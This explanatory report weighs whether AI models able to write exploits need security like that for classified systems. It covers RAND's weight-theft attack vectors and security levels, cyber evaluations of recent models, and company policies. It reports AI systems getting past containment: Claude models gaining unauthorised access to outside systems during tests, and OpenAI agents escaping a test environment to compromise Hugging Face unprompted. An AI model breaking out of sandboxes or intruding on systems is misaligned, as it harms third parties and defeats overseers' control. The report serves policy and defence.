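# Does an AI model that can write exploits need the security used for classified systems?

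## What can be stolen or misused, and how are attackers and defences graded?

Large language models are AI programs that read and write text, including computer code. Some can now find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Defenders want to use this skill to repair their own systems before criminals and hostile states use it to break in. Governments already protect dangerous information with accredited buildings, isolated networks, approved encryption and staff with security clearances. Whether AI companies should keep exploit-writing models under similar controls is now a practical policy question, and the answer depends largely on what an adversary could take.

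### Weights, outputs and exploits

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, when a procedure adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US non-profit research organisation, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write (four tokens make about three words). At that price, the sum spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief who has the weights avoids almost all of the training cost but still needs suitable computers and the model's architecture,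 which is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights.

Ordinary users never have access to the weights. They type a request into a website, or their software sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. In a data centre, machines holding the weights calculate which token is likely to come next, pick one, add it to the text and repeat. They send back only the finished text. This arrangement, called hosting, lets the company screen requests, keep logs, limit the number of queries and close accounts. Someone running a stolen copy of the weights can leave out all of these controls.

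The model output that matters most here is the exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow, such as handing over data or running the attacker's own program. For example, a program might set aside room for a name of a hundred characters but fail to check the length of what it receives, so that a longer entry overwrites neighbouring memory. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a corrected version, called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw for which the maker has no patch yet, usually because it does not know of the flaw. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to respond. Attackers reportedly used Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems stayed vulnerable long afterwards because their operators had not installed the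 patch.

Zero-days are scarce enough to sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, depending on the platform, according to RAND. It also cites its own 2017 research, in which a median of five years passed before anyone else detected a flaw that an exploit developer had found. A model that finds such flaws cheaply could end that scarcity. An exploit is also hard to guard because it is a small file that works without the model that wrote it, and it keeps its value until the maker patches the flaw and users install the patch.

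### Four ways out

The most serious loss is a copy of the model's weights, because nobody can recall it. By 2024 this had happened to at least one leading model and, in RAND's view, arguably to a second. RAND cites press reports about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

An outsider can also use the hosted model without permission, without copying its weights. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills, to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly got in on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier breach at another firm. The group had not used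 the model for attacks. Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, concluded that China must already have breached the model too, but that is a guess. The incident involved borrowed access, and neither account suggests that anyone copied the weights.

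Rivals can also use distillation, a slower method that trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in warning about industrial-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. The advisory names six firms and describes billions of tokens extracted over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

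The remaining threat is an authorised user who misuses an output or passes it on. The closest documented parallel did not involve AI. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, took national-security software from his employer over three years and sold it to a Russian broker. The material included at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He received an 87-month prison sentence, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Intelligence agencies also lose exploits. RAND notes that Chinese state hacking groups have several times gained access to flaws the NSA was using, in one case at least four years before the flaw was discovered.

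The table lists four kinds of control against these routes. Hosting security covers the buildings, machines, networks and staff around the weights. Identity checks establish who is behind an account. Limits on use include caps on queries and safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that block or reroute dangerous requests and answers. Handling of outputs means rules on who may see, store and share them.

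| Route | Hosting security | Identity checks | Limits on use | Handling of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Main defence | Little effect on a thief who needs no account | None once the copy is out | None |
| Someone uses the hosted model without permission | Helps if it extends to contractors' systems | Main defence | Reduce the damage | Little effect on an intruder |
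| A rival trains on outputs | Little effect, since the queries arrive as ordinary traffic | Help, unless the rival hides behind other names | Main defence | Little effect, since the rival already holds the text |
| An authorised user misuses or leaks an output | None | Deter some, but this user has passed them | Block some requests | Main defence |

Better hosting security helps mostly with the top row. RAND's report has nearly the same scope. It covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and it includes distillation because a good enough mimic is almost as useful to an attacker as the original. It does not cover the misuse of legitimate access. RAND writes that even the strongest storage device it proposes "does not protect against abuse of legitimate APIs". A company could therefore meet every requirement for guarding the weights and still return a working exploit to a customer who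 asked for one.

### How weights could be stolen

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government national-security staff who specialise in information security. They used the interviews and published evidence to list 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They included a technique if there was evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for uses that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The vast majority have been used in practice, although mostly against targets other than AI companies.

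Fifteen of the 38 attack vectors are ordinary digital intrusion. Four of these run unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw. Four compromise passwords or other credentials, four undermine the system that controls access, and three bypass it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Another five are specific to AI, including distillation and attempts to reconstruct weights from a model's answers. Three depend on unusual access to data or networks, such as picking up signals that machines leak or reaching an air-gapped computer, which has no outside network connection. Seven are physical and range from planting a device to a military takeover. Three work through suppliers, and the last five work through people, by means such as bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

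A company cannot make up for weakness against one kind of attack by spending more on defences against another. For example, excellent software security does not protect against a bribed engineer. RAND's experts agreed fairly well on digital attacks and much less on spying, physical entry and supply chains, where little is publicly known. They gave eight of the attack vectors the lowest feasibility score for everyone below the level of a capable state, so a company can reasonably ignore those eight only if it is planning for criminals and not for states.

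### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND's five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) describe a single attack operation by its people, time and money, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. A system's security level (SL1 to SL5) is the highest class it can probably withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints both scales.

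| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operations | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
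| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | One year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes grade operations, and one country can mount several classes of them. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants it. Insiders first appear in the scale at OC3 because they already have access that outsiders must work to get, so a company at SL2 has no assurance against its own staff.

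RAND makes weaker claims for its higher security levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by leading states. The attacker classes also reflect hacking as it was in 2024, when having many zero-days was characteristic of states. RAND stresses that the number matters, because monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may fail against one with fifty. If models make zero-days easy to obtain, a small team could resemble a higher class in this one respect, though it would still lack a state's spies, legal cover and physical reach.

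### What the higher levels demand

The two lowest levels are good commercial practice: multifactor login, prompt software updates, encrypted weights and, at SL2, a rule that weights stay on servers and off laptops. Each higher level adds to the requirements of those below it.

At SL3 the company keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised researchers work through software that makes copying hard. RAND suggests that no more than 50 people should work directly with the weights, inside an isolated network, and that no more than 20 should be able to make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company screens its employees, hires elite outside teams to attack its systems, and watches queries for signs of distillation or dangerous content. It also has two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.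 These rules make daily work harder, since many existing research tools, including popular debuggers, give their users full access to the weights.

SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. The weights are kept physically separate from the outside world. Simple, purpose-built devices carry requests in and answers out, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. RAND calls for confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed region and releases nothing except the model's response. Guards and electronic systems stop any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval, and phones and laptops are kept away from them. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions. The number of security layers rises to four. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements.

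At SL5, training and any research that uses the weights directly run on a completely isolated network, and data leaves it rarely and only after several people have reviewed it. Models that serve customers would run inside sealed, tamper-proof devices that answer requests but cannot release the weights, an idea RAND took from the hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys. Armed guards watch the site, nobody works on the system alone, and software comes from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. The defences have eight independent layers. At this level RAND also asks for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret sensitive compartmented information, the most restricted category, although it does not require government accreditation.

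RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Customers reach a commercial model over the internet, and no combination of existing products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The sealed devices that might have solved the problem did not exist, and RAND left open how they would work across the many processors that a large model needs. It expected the necessary measures to take perhaps five years to develop and deploy, and thought companies would probably need help from national-security agencies. Part of SL4 was also not ready, because confidential computing on AI processors was immature in mid-2024 and lacked protection against physical tampering. RAND has since published a facility design for SL5, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*.

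The upper half of the scale rests more on expert judgement than on tests, and the experts disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed on SL1 and SL2, where experience is plentiful. The RAND report therefore presents the levels as benchmarks for calibration, not as a standard, and takes no position on which model needs which level.

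A rival or a state might also want algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to these insights and list 44 attack vectors with five matching insight security levels. Their central measure is compartmentalisation, which limits how much of a secret any one person or system holds. Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some are short enough to give away in a conversation.

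## How good are current models at finding and exploiting software flaws?

An attacker who wants to break into an organisation through an unknown flaw has to find the flaw, write an exploit for it and complete an intrusion. The intrusion usually involves moving through several machines to reach the data or controls the attacker wants. A model can be good at one of these three tasks and poor at another. Most tests measure only one or two, so a high score does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack. Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available in April 2026 in a limited release called Project Glasswing.

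### Writing exploits

Anthropic's best-known result involves Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the programs embedded in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then tested whether its models could write exploits for the old version. According to the system card, the technical document published with Mythos Preview, the model being tested received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and made five attempts from each, or 250 in all. To succeed fully, it had to read a secret and copy it elsewhere on the machine, which a web page's code should never be able to do.

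Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. It could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would also have to get past the sandbox to take over a real user's machine. Mythos Preview has gotten past a browser's sandbox at least once, with an exploit that combined four flaws in the browser.

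Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. It grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, full control over what the program does next, in ten fully patched programs. Ten is a small share of 7,000 attempts, but an attacker may need only one success, and the attempts can run in parallel.

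Mythos Preview can also write exploits for flaws that are already public. Anthropic tested it on flaws in Firefox and the core of Microsoft Windows that became public in January and February 2026, after the model's training data ends. It produced working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Carlini and colleagues report that the model also wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it, in less than a day and for less than $2,000. Attackers learn that a flaw exists when its patch is released, and organisations often take weeks to install the patch.

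These results come from the company that sells the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made its own estimate in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, was about three months ahead. The estimate is only partly independent because some of the underlying scores come from the AI companies.

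The comparison with GPT-5.5 matters because Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up. Epoch AI thinks this impression came partly from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly from benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score. Harder benchmarks have since shown a gap between them. These include ExploitGym, which contains 898 real flaws and switches off the standard protections, and ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and leaves those protections on. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview did lead in exploit writing, but only by a matter of months.

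### Finding flaws

The oldest flaw Anthropic has described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and other core internet equipment. The flaw let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. Anthropic found it by running Mythos Preview on the OpenBSD code about a thousand times. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

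Some flaws can do damage without giving an attacker control. Mythos Preview also found serious flaws that it could not exploit. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to separate customers who share a computer. The model found a way for one customer to corrupt the host computer's memory but failed to turn it into a working exploit. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Anthropic thinks that flaw would be hard to exploit.

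By April, Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws it believed were of high or critical severity. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic estimated from this sample that reviewers would confirm more than a thousand critical flaws. Fewer than 1% of the potential flaws had been fully patched by then, partly because people had to check each report before sending it to the software's maker.

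Later figures show a sharp rise in confirmed flaws, although they do not track the flaws on Anthropic's original list. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding more than 271 flaws in Firefox, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations using the model. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

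It is less clear how much of this rise is due to a better model. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The curl project, which maintains a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before it tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. The security company AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw that is already public is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than curl's.

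Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That would save a lot of work, since human review takes up much of the time. A working exploit also proves that a flaw is real, so progress in writing exploits helps with finding flaws. Early users still had to direct the models and check their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

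Anthropic's later models show that a model can also be good at finding flaws without being as good at exploiting them. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, describes improvements in identifying flaws but places the model "substantially behind Mythos 5" in exploiting them. A company that bases a model's security on how well it finds flaws could therefore overestimate the danger.

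### Completing an intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed independent results. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

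AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack because the model has to carry out a long series of steps across many machines in a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary IT in that network, not on the industrial part.

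AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in the first published result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 later came close to completing that range, according to The Decoder.

AISI also measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI's tasks can measure little further progress, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

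The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. An outside tester whose results appear in Anthropic's system card reached a similar conclusion. An early version of the model completed a simulated corporate attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it could not find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Both testers saw better results when the model worked for longer, so their figures may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

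Some AI models have also broken into real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so a model does not always need to be as strong as Mythos Preview to break into a real system. Four incidents are little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, however.

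In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner made the much bolder claim that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. There are good reasons to doubt that it did this from outside against staff who were trying to stop it, which would go far beyond anything in the published tests. Classified networks are normally isolated from the public internet, so a model in a commercial data centre could not reach them unless someone connected it or installed a copy inside. A test that began that way would show how far an intruder could spread after getting in, as AISI's ranges do, but would leave out the hardest part of attacking an isolated network. "Broken into" could also mean only that Mythos found a flaw in a copy of a system's software, which is much easier than reaching secret data on the live system while its defenders watch. Without details of how Mythos got access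 and what it did, the claim gives reason to worry about weaknesses inside classified networks but doesn't show that Mythos could break into them from the internet.

### The newest models

The most detailed recent results are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate it. One of Irregular's test suites, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model is given a goal and must work out how to reach it. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group, Elite.

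During these tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, though Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a full attack would need a second exploit.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whole operations, including planning and recovery from mistakes. Epoch AI collected scores from several companies and confirmed with Irregular that the scores were comparable. The table also includes Irregular's own results for the two newer OpenAI models.

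| Model | Developer | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra improved much less at avoiding detection, succeeding at 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker on a monitored network needs this skill, but AISI's ranges do not require it.

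OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which its safety policy requires much stronger protections. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which resembles the first condition. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both assessments can be right if many well-protected systems are not fully hardened, but it remains unclear how capable the model is against the best-defended targets.

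Anthropic has continued to improve the Mythos models, but in smaller steps. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Anthropic then found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November 2026. Anthropic reported that it was better at finding flaws and less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). The sandbox result describes how the model tends to behave, so it does not show that the model is less able to escape when a user wants it to.

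### How far behind are open-weight models?

Companies such as China's DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download them, run them and remove their safeguards. Guarding a closed model's weights delays access to its capabilities only briefly if a comparable open-weight model will soon be available.

AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the 4-month figure on 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. The 7-month figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives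 the range results less weight because it has so few ranges. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

The open models were cheaper to run. One long attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users can make up for some of a cheap model's weakness by running it more times, especially when searching for flaws.

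This does not mean that an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by the summer. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the large jump in April, and AISI warned that open models might not make that jump as quickly. If the 4-to-7-month gap had held, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But the next major Chinese release, Kimi K3, trailed leading US models by a wide margin in exploit writing, according to The Decoder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tracked both countries' models since early 2025, and over that time Chinese models have steadily improved but stayed behind American ones.

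## How well do AI companies protect their models now?

The leading AI companies have built defences against criminals, industrial spies and some of their own staff. None has shown publicly that it could stop a foreign intelligence agency determined to steal its models' weights. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular review of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic left such attackers outside the scope of its protections and wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop them, according to a security blog's reading of the document, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nearly everything the public knows about these defences comes from the companies themselves, which leave out details that might help an attacker.

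### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic grades its protections on its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), which does not match RAND's. In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and not because of any concern about hacking.

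One part of ASL-3 limits what users can get out of the model, and the other protects the weights with more than 100 controls, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. A hacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. Company devices run only approved software (allowlisting), which stops less sophisticated malware. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called this control preliminary.

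Anthropic acknowledged that many of the other controls are ordinary practice at security-conscious companies. Outside specialists simulate attacks, and decoys inside the network help reveal intruders. Anthropic had planned for some decoys to be fake model weights, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% that the standard called for.

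Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so the controls did not yet apply everywhere. The August 2026 Risk Report suggests this is still true. It lists ten controls on the weights, including the two-person rule, a divided network and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Six have caveats, which Anthropic blacked out in the public version. ai.rud.is points out that readers cannot tell which six controls the caveats apply to.

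Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against activist and criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. It also excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, those who have or can request access to systems that process them. Anthropic calls these employees "sophisticated" insiders. Among employees, the standard covers only "basic" insiders, who have no such access.

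RAND designed SL3 to withstand disgruntled employees, including those who work with the weights. Despite its similar name, ASL-3 falls short of that standard, at least on paper.

Anthropic originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month ASL-3 took effect. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues mainly that the danger from weapons such as biological ones depends on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers a jailbreak, a request worded to get past the safeguards, more likely to allow this than a theft, and adds that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Anthropic left out states because it expected further testing to show that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do.

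Both arguments are weaker for a model that writes exploits. A government with a stolen copy could search its rivals' software for flaws on a scale no human team could match, and it would have good reason not to share the copy. The theft would be dangerous even if nobody else got the weights. An insider would need only one buyer, and Peter Williams found one for the exploit components he stole from his employer.

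According to ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs in how much its safeguard classifiers block. Every data centre that serves Fable 5 therefore holds the weights of a model that can write exploits, and vetting the users of Mythos 5 does not reduce the number of places from which a thief could copy them.

### Anthropic's promises about states

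Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The later levels, which would have dealt with the strongest attackers, stayed largely undefined.

In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that approach. Anthropic (2026) justified the change by saying that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. Finally, it argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

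Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. There is a case for the change, since a promise that nobody can keep does not protect anything. But inadequate security used to be a reason to stop work, and now Anthropic mostly has to describe the gap in its next Risk Report. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model able to automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and it does not.

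Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns hacking, so no level of skill at writing exploits triggers a security requirement under the policy. In practice, Anthropic protects the weights of its most powerful models under ASL-3 because of what those models can do with chemistry and biology.

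The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two of the thresholds. The first is when a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and the second is when it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. At the second threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make even users backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 may not be enough for that, because leading states would probably make a model that could automate research a top-priority target, and only SL5 is meant for such targets.

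Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach the automation threshold as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is a broad programme to harden its internal systems, and it aims to complete "a strong majority" of the listed improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to the programme, because it is building more of its own. Anthropic publishes such goals and grades its own progress towards them, but they are not binding.

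The company has also experimented with much stricter security on a small scale. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows how its view changed during 2026. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to the physical controls that would accompany them. A second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one.

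### OpenAI and the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, unlike Anthropic's policy, treats hacking ability as a reason for more protection. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Safeguards during development help prevent theft because a thief can copy the weights long before any customer uses the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, so cyber ability has already led to stricter rules at OpenAI.

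The two thresholds cannot be converted into RAND levels because they describe how dangerous a model is without specifying which attackers its weights should be safe from. OpenAI has also published less than Anthropic about how it protects its weights. OpenAI (2025) referred to significant investments in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, partly to protect unreleased weights, but gave no list of controls comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and most of the current text dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

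OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing their cyber skills with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A company that hosts a model with such skills must therefore protect its systems from the model as well as from outside attackers.

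OpenAI responded by halting some work and rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests models. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements. Programs that run model-written code need stronger isolation, and riskier work must be cut off from the internet so that compromising one component is not enough to get out. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. The strictest rules apply to Astra and other models built for cyber work. In August, a significant number of jobs had yet to move to the new environments.

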